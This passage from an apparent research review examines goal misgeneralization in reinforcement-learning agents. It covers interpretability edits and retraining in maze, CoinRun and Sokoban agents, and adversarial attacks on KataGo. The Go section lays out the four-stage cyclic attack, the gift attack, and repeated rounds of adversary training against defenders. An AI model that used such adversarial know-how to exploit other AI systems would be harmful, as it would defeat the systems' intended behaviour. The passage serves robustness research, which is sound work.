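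These figures don't show how often the agent reached its destination. If it had a 0.695 chance of making the right move at each step, it would follow a 10-step route without deviating only 2.6 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after some wasted moves. The figures also include squares on the way to the corner, where the agent would often have gone without any edit.

The edits made the direct route more likely at every distance between the target and the path to the corner, but its probability still fell as the target moved further from that path. This limits their use as a correction, because the agent is also more likely to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner.

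Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network must have other ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels, much as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The result also suggests that retargeting can't do much about the fault, even if the target is written at the square where the cheese already is, because the agent fails to reach real cheese in 28.6 per cent of the mazes where it has a choice. Adding the cheese vector, which strengthens the same signal, had no effect.

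Even if the edit worked perfectly, someone would have to supply the position of the cheese in every maze. Bush and colleagues face the same problem when they steer their Sokoban agent to a solution in a level it normally fails. The agent moves towards its intended goal, but the researchers have chosen the route. To correct the agent's own planning, they would need an edit that works in levels nobody has solved for it.

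Mini and colleagues didn't compare their edits with retraining. They present steering the agent without training or extra data as an advantage of the method, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand the network. But the edits that worked don't correct the fault, so they can't replace retraining for a developer who wants the mouse to find the cheese.

### Improving play on larger Sokoban boards

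The Sokoban edits let an agent solve levels it could not solve before. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the outer walls. Its convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the output head, which turns their activations into a move, accepts only a 10×10 grid.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this head. They had found channels in the last layer that represent the agent's next move, and they used probes to read that move at every square of the board. They then combined the average reading, the maximum reading and the proportion of squares with a positive reading into a single decision, using weights they trained to imitate the old head on 3,000 levels. The new head has 135 parameters, compared with about 800,000 in the old one, and it picked the same move as the old head 77.9 per cent of the time on levels of medium difficulty.

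They tested the altered agent on a large set of levels from other Sokoban collections:

| Size of board | Levels solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13 |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19 |
| Neither side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 | 45 |

Without extra thinking time, the agent solved 14 of the 19 large levels in one collection but none of the 48 in another. It generally did better on collections that people also find easier. The largest board it solved was 14×27. Size was only part of the difficulty, since the agent also failed more than half of the levels that would have fitted on the original board.

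Replacing the head extends the agent's range rather than repairing a fault, because the original network could not take a larger board as input. The change is also only partly an edit, since the new head had to learn from the old one. A developer who knew nothing about the next-move channels could have trained another small head to imitate the old one in much the same way. Without a comparison with such a head, it is hard to say how much the interpretation contributed, though it probably made the new head much simpler.

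#### Strengthening a plan that fades

The new head let researchers study why the agent failed on large boards. In a zig-zag level, the agent has to move boxes through a series of long lanes. It solved these levels at sizes up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the reason in 2025 by looking at the path channels on a different large level. The activations weakened as the plan got longer, and the plan stopped growing after 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets were never very far apart during training, so the network never needed to keep a longer plan active. The researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2, which helped the plan extend further.

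A simple model shows why the size of this factor matters. Suppose the signal keeps a fraction $g$ of its strength each time the plan grows by one square, so a fraction $g^n$ remains after $n$ squares.

| Factor applied to the weights | $g$ | Strength after 20 squares | Strength after 100 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 9.6 | over 80,000 |

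The value 0.80 is illustrative, and the real network limits its activations, so they can't grow like this. But the model reproduces the general pattern of the results. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of a level in which the plan has to back out of a dead end; the original network had solved this level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. On much larger levels, the plan faded again.

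With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and the network could not switch to another route. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and chaotically. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their main text that 1.4 worked, but in the detailed account in their appendix they report that 1.2 worked and 1.4 failed.

The successes come from only two layouts, each in several sizes, and the researchers designed both. They show that strengthening the weights can overcome the fading, but not how many of the 484 large levels the strengthened network would solve, or whether it still plays ordinary levels as well as before. The second question is important because the edit changes weights the network uses on every board.

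The edit was also broader than the explanation behind it. Taufeeque and colleagues had identified the kernels that extend a plan, which suggested strengthening only the kernels of the path channels. Strengthening all the weights that update the memory worked better than this, and better than multiplying every weight in the network. They knew from the mechanism what kind of change to make and roughly where, but they still had to find the best version by trial and error.

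Of the edits to the maze and Sokoban agents, this one comes closest to a repair. Taufeeque and colleagues identified a specific cause of failure and changed the network to counteract it, and the agent then solved levels it had previously failed. But those boards were of a size it had never trained on, so the edit extended the agent's range rather than correcting failures within it. The researchers compared the edited network with the unedited one, not with a network trained on larger boards. A fair comparison would train the original network further on, for example, 20×20 boards, and then test it and the edited network on even larger ones.

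#### Faults that don't depend on the size of the board

The Sokoban agent also makes mistakes that seem unrelated to distance. In one level, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. In another, where two routes are equally good, it takes three steps to the right, goes back to where it started and then goes left. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to write one of the two routes into the activations at the first step, and the agent then followed that route without the detour. This removed the mistake, but only in one level and with a route the researchers had chosen.

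Correcting such mistakes in general would require finding the part of the network that causes them. Inspecting channels by hand is slow. One way to automate it is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained several on the Sokoban network. All the interpretable features they found already existed as single channels, and the features for the agent's next move scored an average of 5.9 points lower on F1 than the corresponding channels. They did not use the autoencoders to edit the agent, but their results suggest that a developer would gain little from using them on this network. Autoencoders might be more useful on a network that spreads its concepts across many channels.

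In chess, Sandmann and colleagues' steering corrected mistakes on ordinary boards, but that result comes from positions where the network had gone wrong. Playing complete games between the steered network and the original could show whether the edit improves the network's play.

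## Retraining on more varied levels: CoinRun and mazes

The edits to the maze agent could turn it away from the cheese but didn't make it seek the cheese more reliably. In both mazes and CoinRun, changing the training levels does make agents pursue the intended goal more often, and a developer can change the levels without knowing anything about the network.

### Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the levels

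Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. They tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. Randomly placing the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000) greatly reduced this failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

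The researchers presented the rates as a graph. A reader of their 2021 version remarked that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels had cut goal misgeneralization to about a third of its original rate. The same reader noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, and suggested that some agents had learned that running right was not enough before they were skilled enough to do anything harder. But in the 2021 version the researchers counted deaths and stuck agents on levels with randomly placed coins, and fetching a coin from an awkward ledge may be riskier than running past it. In the 2022 paper they counted capability failures on levels like those in training, which is a fairer test of whether an agent has kept its old skills. The paper's discussion of the results covers only the fall in goal misgeneralization.

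This experiment prevented the fault rather than correcting it, because each agent trained from scratch on its own mixture of levels. Training the faulty agent further might be quicker, or it might be slow if, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, the network has stopped passing on information about coins. For an agent that trains in 30 hours, the choice between starting again and training further hardly matters.

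### Widening the area where the reward appears

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. In one set of training levels, it was equally likely to be 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the way along. In tests on 1,000 levels for each of ten training runs, agents trained on these levels also collected coins placed anywhere else. The range was narrow, but the coin was away from the end in two-thirds of the training levels, far more than 2 per cent.

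The same approach worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and varied its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. For example, the agent that Mini and colleagues edited had trained with a 5×5 region and still missed the cheese in 28.6 per cent of the mazes where it had a choice.

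The difference may arise because an agent can do perfectly in either kind of training by following the shortcut until the reward is close and then going to it. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left, so running right brings it closer to the coin wherever the coin is. In a maze, heading for the top right can take the mouse away from the cheese. An agent with the same half-learned goal would pass the CoinRun test and fail the maze test. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the CoinRun results make retraining look easier than it usually is.

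### Why random layouts didn't help

CoinRun's layouts were already random, and the fault appeared anyway. In the simplified value function described earlier, where the network adds $c$ points for the coin and $w$ for the wall, every ordinary level gives the same equation, $c + w = 2$, so even a hundred thousand layouts can't determine $c$ and $w$ separately. A level where the coin appears without the wall and should still add 2 points gives a second equation, $c = 2$, so $w$ must be 0. Real networks don't just add points for objects, but more variety still helps only if it makes the shortcut and the intended goal lead to different scores.

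Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows the same thing with colour and shape. They trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent couldn't use location as a shortcut. But moving the line did not separate its colour from its shape. When they then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

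The factor that needs to vary may be the length of the episode rather than the layout of the level. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a grid where apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. In 25-step episodes, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible. When agents trained on these episodes played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The correction was to train on longer episodes, which a developer who only rearranged the apples and monsters would have missed.

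### How the researchers knew what to vary

Langosco and colleagues got the idea of moving the coin from knowing that the game always put it at the far right, not from studying a network. They set out to show that this placement could produce a wrong goal. Other researchers had already proposed the maze experiment and one with keys and chests. Anyone who read the code that generates CoinRun levels could have found the coin's fixed position, so the best-known correction in this field didn't depend on knowledge of the mechanism.

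That was an easy case because the researchers were looking for this kind of fault. For a developer with a finished agent, many things never changed in training, and most of them are probably harmless. Shah and colleagues call anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity a core difficulty, and they would like someone to measure what fraction of these unvaried features cause goal misgeneralization when they change.

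Knowing how the policy works could shorten the list. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The agent trained on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. A person could tell from the rules alone that the agent had learned to solve this one layout, not to reach the goal in general, and tests with the goal and lava in other places confirmed it. The example is encouraging but limited, because the grid was designed to test for this fault, the agent got stuck when things moved (which is closer to a capability failure), and a small tree is much easier to read than a convolutional network.

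### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a network usually develops interpretable features for an aspect of the game, such as its colours or its objects, if and only if the training levels vary enough in that aspect. They called this the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and they could interpret only the features that detect objects. The earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised the game's few colour patterns, and the later layers combined objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

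The argument for "only if" is that an agent trained on a few levels can succeed by memorising them, so it doesn't need features that work on other levels. Hilton and colleagues make a weaker claim for "if", because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of training levels across seven settings and trained two agents at each. Two researchers then independently judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without knowing how many levels it had been trained on.

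| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) | Range of judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

The second column averages the two agents, and the third averages the four combinations of agent and researcher. All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so those trained on 100 levels had largely memorised them.

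The trend is clear, but the judgements are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave a figure of 52.5 per cent and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, because an agent that has memorised its levels tends to have a smoothly rising value estimate. They stopped judging once they thought the trend was obvious, which introduces some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". Giving the game more varied graphics didn't make their artificial pictures of what each channel responds to any clearer, perhaps because the agent could ignore that kind of variety.

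The most closely analysed agent completed about 99.5 per cent of ordinary levels and had many readable features, but it still ignored misplaced coins. Every new level in the table also had its coin at the far right. Training on more layouts therefore made the agents better at handling new layouts and made their object features easier to read, but it did not affect their tendency to ignore misplaced coins.

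If the hypothesis is right, the mechanistic route will work worst on the agents with the most faults, because narrow training produces both more faults and less readable features. A developer might do better to retrain on varied levels first and then examine the network as a check. Unreadable features could also be a sign that the training levels are too alike. For the coin fault, the hypothesis implies that agents trained with randomly placed coins should have a coin feature that responds to coins anywhere, not just beside a wall. Running the attribution tools on such agents would test this.

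*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) proposes using a network's weights without anyone having to interpret them. A predictor learns to estimate, from the weights of Minigrid and CoinRun agents, how well each agent will generalize, and the training algorithm then favours weights with better predicted generalization. Whether this helps with the coin fault depends on which levels supply the scores that the predictor learns from, because the faulty agent generalizes very well to new levels of the ordinary kind.

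### Training on the levels with the most regret

A developer may have a few levels that expose the fault without knowing which they are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the shortcut perfectly there and still lose reward. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing and that the total reward on any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always follows the shortcut loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

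$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 \;=\; \alpha$$

Training never finds exactly the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the shortcut. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, making 2 per cent of the training levels distinguishing ones would not guarantee that training avoids the shortcut. This shows only that the fault is possible, and in CoinRun 2 per cent did help a great deal.

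The alternative is to minimise the agent's regret on the worst mixture of levels instead of maximising its average score:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels chosen by a program called the adversary, and $G$ is the expected regret of policy $\pi$ on that mixture. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has no regret on any level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum then has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture the adversary could have chosen, including one consisting only of distinguishing levels, however rare those levels were at the start.

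Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical versions. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the results that have high regret. The researchers compared these with ordinary training on random levels in three maze games:

- *Cheese in the Corner*, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner
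- *Cheese on a Dish*, where the cheese usually shares a square with a dish
- *Keys and Chests*, where the agent needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests, which usually outnumber the keys

Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and chest games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent. The best combination, ACCEL with a program that solves each level to calculate the regret exactly, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

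Most games have no such solver. The practical substitute compares the agent's current score on a level with its best score there so far. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one now, its estimated regret is zero, even though it could have opened two more, which gives the adversary no basis for keeping the level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

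With this method, the developer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but someone still has to build a generator that can put the cheese elsewhere and a reward that is correct when it does. If there are no distinguishing levels to start from, level replay can't produce them, and ACCEL can produce them only if its random changes are of the right kind. The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun, because even the best policy may then have some regret.

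### Learning the goal from levels without rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, deal with a situation in which the developer has levels with misplaced coins but no reward signal for them. Their method, ACE, works in four steps:

1. Train the agent on ordinary levels, with rewards.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with random coins for 50 time steps each, without any reward.
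3. Compare the new pictures with the old ones and produce two candidate reward functions that both fit the training levels. In this case, one rewards reaching the right-hand end and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate, let the person choose, and train the agent for another 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward.

A "prudent" version skips the person's choice and trains the agent on the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested on 50,000 levels with random coins.

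| Agent | Levels where it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50 |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42 |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than four-fold improvement because they count only the coins collected beyond the 55.50 per cent that random moves to the right would get. The success rate itself rose by 12.6 percentage points, and the agent still missed the coin in 28.3 per cent of levels. The researchers didn't compare this agent with one trained on the true reward in levels with randomly placed coins, which would show how much of the remaining failure is due to the method.

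Even so, the result shows that a fairly short period of retraining can change what a CoinRun agent pursues, since the extra 100,000 steps are a two-thousandth of the original 200 million. ACE also helps a person see what to vary, because the two pictures show that the coin is no longer at the end of the level. But ACE is a company's proprietary algorithm, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE makes the comparison in step 3, so other researchers can't easily check whether it would work as well on a less obvious pair of goals.

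### Asking for help

Trinh and colleagues left the faulty agent as it was and let it hand over control to an expert when it seemed unsure. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent gave to its possible moves. With one measure, the agent called the expert whenever its most likely move had a probability below a threshold. They set each threshold at a percentile of the values measured on ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile produced requests on about 20 per cent of time steps.

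All five measures helped the agent get more coins in tests on 1,000 levels. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin was in view. Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the activations in the agent's next-to-last layer than on the picture. When the detector examined the activations, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the misplaced coin.

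Asking the expert for help at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five uncertainty measures and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. A signal from inside the network can only reflect what the network represents, and training had apparently never required this network to represent the coin separately from the end of the level.

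The expert was a CoinRun agent that stood in for a human supervisor. It had learned to find misplaced coins by training on levels that contained them.

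## Retraining against adversaries: the case of Go

Go is a harder test of retraining than CoinRun because a Go opponent can look for another way to win after a developer corrects the agent, while CoinRun's levels stay the same. The developer of the Go program KataGo began training it against a known fault in December 2022, and researchers have since trained several new adversaries to test whether the fault is gone.

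### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19×19, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board.

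Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it and dead if its owner can't save it. They usually leave dead stones where they are, because capturing them would waste moves. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive, and a mistake about a large group can lose the game.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses both to explore possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, or steps of exploration. With a single visit, KataGo plays from the network's suggestions alone. Testers estimated that with 64 visits, its networks from late 2023 were already stronger than the highest-rated human player in history.

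### How the cyclic attack works

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest network from June 2022, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. The opponent's search program used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so they needed to run the network but not to see its weights.

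Their first opponent found a simple trick. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules gave the opponent more points, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers responded with a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. Correcting this fault required neither retraining nor an explanation of the network. But when they trained another opponent against the patched program, it found a much more serious fault, which it exploited in four stages:

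1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up to form a loop.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the loop from the outside.
4. It fills the loop's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo has many chances to save the loop, for example by capturing the small group inside it. Wang and colleagues thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move in one game they analysed. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the loop was captured.

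The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, but it ranked at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have used cyclic attacks against several other strong programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The fault is therefore a general misjudgement that many Go programs share, and an attacker can exploit it without repeating an exact sequence of moves.

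More search makes the attack less effective, but it isn't a practical cure. The adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also picked five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits at the last position in each where it could still have won, but it chose a losing move every time.

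### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: KataGo's own retraining on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. They trained at least one new adversary against each. The table also includes Wang and colleagues' results for the networks from June 2022 and May 2023.

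| Agent | Fresh adversary | Adversary's training compute (% of agent's) | Adversary's wins with less search by the agent | With more search by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-built positions | Cyclic | 13 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | Cyclic | 13 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
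| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | "Gift" | 6 | 91% at 512 | Drops sharply above 1,024 |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-built positions | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 9 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Agent after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Agent after nine rounds | Cyclic, "atari" | 5 | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Agent after nine rounds | Cyclic, "stall" | 9 | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |
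| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467 | Not given | 78% at 65,536 |

Each adversary's compute share includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Wang and colleagues put the original adversary's share at 14 per cent, but Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's own training had used more compute than that figure assumed.

### Retraining on hand-built positions

David Wu, who created KataGo, began training it to resist cyclic attacks in December 2022. KataGo normally trains by playing complete games against itself. Wu started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. He spent several hours building contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As players found other kinds of loop, he added more positions, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

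The retraining worked against the original adversary. That adversary had won all 50 of its games against a KataGo network from just before the change, using 200 visits. Against the network from May 2023, it won none of 400 games when KataGo searched and 5.9 per cent of 2,000 games when it didn't.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against retrained networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the December 2023 network, which had received about 3.3 times as much adversarial training. They found another cyclic attack and the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop.

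Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games. But Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which captured a larger, oblong loop and won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. They started from Wang and colleagues' adversary for the May 2023 network and trained it for 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). This additional training took 0.7 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training, much less than the 9 per cent in the table. The smaller figure is more relevant to an attacker who already has an adversary that beat an earlier version.

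The defence did not obviously harm KataGo's ordinary play. The networks from December 2023 and May 2024 were both superhuman, and KataGo kept getting stronger while it trained on these positions. But nobody trained an otherwise identical network without them for comparison, so a small loss of strength could have gone unnoticed.

The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024. They didn't test the larger and stronger kind of network that KataGo began releasing that month, because their modified software couldn't run it without more engineering. Their results therefore can't show how vulnerable KataGo's networks are in 2026. The larger networks may resist the known attacks, but the earlier networks did too, and each still lost to a new adversary.

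### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence automates the exchange between Wu and the attackers. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they did the following:

1. They trained the defender until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18 per cent of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.
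2. They froze the defender and trained the adversary against it, stopping when the adversary won most games at a chosen amount of search or had used up its computing budget.

This doesn't require anyone to understand the attack or build positions by hand. It also gives the defender far more practice against adversaries than KataGo's own training, in which such practice made up only a few tenths of a per cent.

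The defender quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each adversary when it used 256 visits, and it kept its defences against all the earlier ones. It remained vulnerable with very little search. The final defender was also somewhat weaker at ordinary Go than the network it had started from, losing 66 per cent of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. The estimated difference was 107 Elo points, and the defender was still far stronger than any person.

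Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender by training the adversary for a ninth round. The adversary won 42 per cent of games even when the defender searched with 65,536 visits. In their summary, they report a 90 per cent win rate for this adversary but don't state how much search the defender used. Training the adversary took 26 per cent as much computing as training the defender, with the computing for earlier adversaries included in both totals.

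They also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate defenders. The first, called "atari" after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, used only 5 per cent of the defender's training compute and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. The other, called "stall" because it begins by passing, won 91 per cent. Both almost always lost when the defender used 4,096 visits, and both had largely stopped improving by the end of training.

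The ninth-round adversary shows that the defender wasn't safe with a normal amount of search. If Tseng and colleagues had tested only the other two adversaries, they could easily have concluded that it was. An adversary that seems stuck may also improve later. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with search.

Most of the compute for this defence went into training the adversaries. The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of defence took 282. Finding enough different ways to lose therefore takes much more compute than removing a known one. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a larger collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust agent, which would require finding attacks with much less compute.

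### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other programs known to have the fault use convolutional networks, though this is only probable for two whose code isn't public. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch use information from every other patch in each layer. They kept KataGo's inputs, output layers and general training method. They did not train the new network on cyclic positions, so this defence changes the agent's design without retraining it on its failures.

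The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse when given the same computation per move. But with enough search, it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it. That rate is low, but remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The compute share of 467 per cent is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's further training took 409 GPU-days.

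### Which attacks reuse the old weakness

Every successful fresh adversary in the table except the gift adversary captures a loop. These adversaries differ in the size and position of the loop, the shape of the group inside it and the way they lure the agent into forming it. The atari adversary, for example, leaves many of its own stones open to capture. The agent could save its loop by capturing some of them, but it connects its own stones instead and loses everything on the next move.

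Tseng and colleagues expect that a human player who knows how to beat one cyclic attack could almost certainly beat all the variations. The retrained agents learned to handle the versions they had met but did not learn a rule that covers the rest, so retraining did not fully correct the flaw.

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. But the rules forbid that capture because it would recreate an earlier position, and the adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input even marks the forbidden moves.

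Retraining on loops probably didn't create the gift weakness. After Tseng and colleagues reported the attack, Wu examined older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The gift adversary nevertheless won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network searched very little. It may be so specialised that it can set up its trap only against the network it trained on.

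The amount of search an agent needs to avoid a trap depends on how many moves pass between its mistake and the loss. In the gift attack, that number is small and fixed, so a moderate search can usually find the danger. A cyclic attacker can induce the decisive mistake much earlier. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games that KataGo lost with relatively little search and 25 that it lost with 10 million visits. The mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second. More search protects better against some of these attacks than others, and it doesn't remove the network's misjudgement.

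### Why loops might confuse the network

Wu offered the most detailed explanation in a 2023 discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a post about the cyclic attack. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer can pass information only to neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along its stones in each direction. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the totals can keep circulating, so that the network counts the same liberties again.

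A simplified formula shows the error. Number the stones along the group, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties beside stone $i$. After $k$ layers, the total that has reached that stone is

$$C_i(k) = \ell_i + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\ell_{i+j}+\ell_{i-j}\right)$$

In a straight row, there are no stones beyond the ends, so those terms are zero and the sum counts each liberty once. In a loop, the numbering starts again after the last stone. If a loop of 20 stones has three liberties and the network has 40 layers, each total travels round the loop twice in each direction, so a stone with no liberty beside it receives a count of 12 instead of 3. A group that the opponent could capture in three moves would then look very safe.

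Wu thought the network had learned this faulty method because large loops matter in fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games. The faulty method works in all the others, and a correct one would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this explanation was broadly right.

Wu's main evidence was that KataGo's misjudgement went away when he edited positions to break the loop, even if the group inside was still surrounded. One participant in the discussion doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve other problems in which a group's liberties are inside it. Wu replied that those problems don't contain a large loop, and that the error appears in loops whether most of the liberties are inside or outside.

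These experiments show that the loop matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties more than once. There is some reason to doubt that it literally does, because ordinary code already supplies liberty counts as part of the input to KataGo's network, so the network doesn't have to count them from scratch. It presumably still has to estimate how many liberties a group could gain or lose in later moves, and it could make a similar error there.

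Another explanation is self-play. If KataGo wrongly judges a loop to be safe, its opponent in training makes the same mistake and has no reason to attack the loop, so neither side learns that it was in danger. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause because it may discourage exploration. This explanation is compatible with Wu's because the network could learn a faulty way of judging loops, and self-play could then fail to expose it.

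### What researchers have found inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for the misjudgement by comparing KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical positions. In each pair, they broke or opened the loop by recolouring one or two stones or moving one stone by one point, without changing the best move or which player was ahead.

Two channels in layer 26 stood out because their activations changed across the whole board when the loop was broken. The change was weaker when the loop was safe from capture anyway. It disappeared in a pair of positions where the loop was already broken and the altered stone did not affect it.

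The same channels also differed between the June 2022 network and a later one trained on cyclic positions, so this training had changed them in much the same way as breaking the loop did. The two networks were similar up to about layer 11, and the differences became pronounced around layers 21 and 22.

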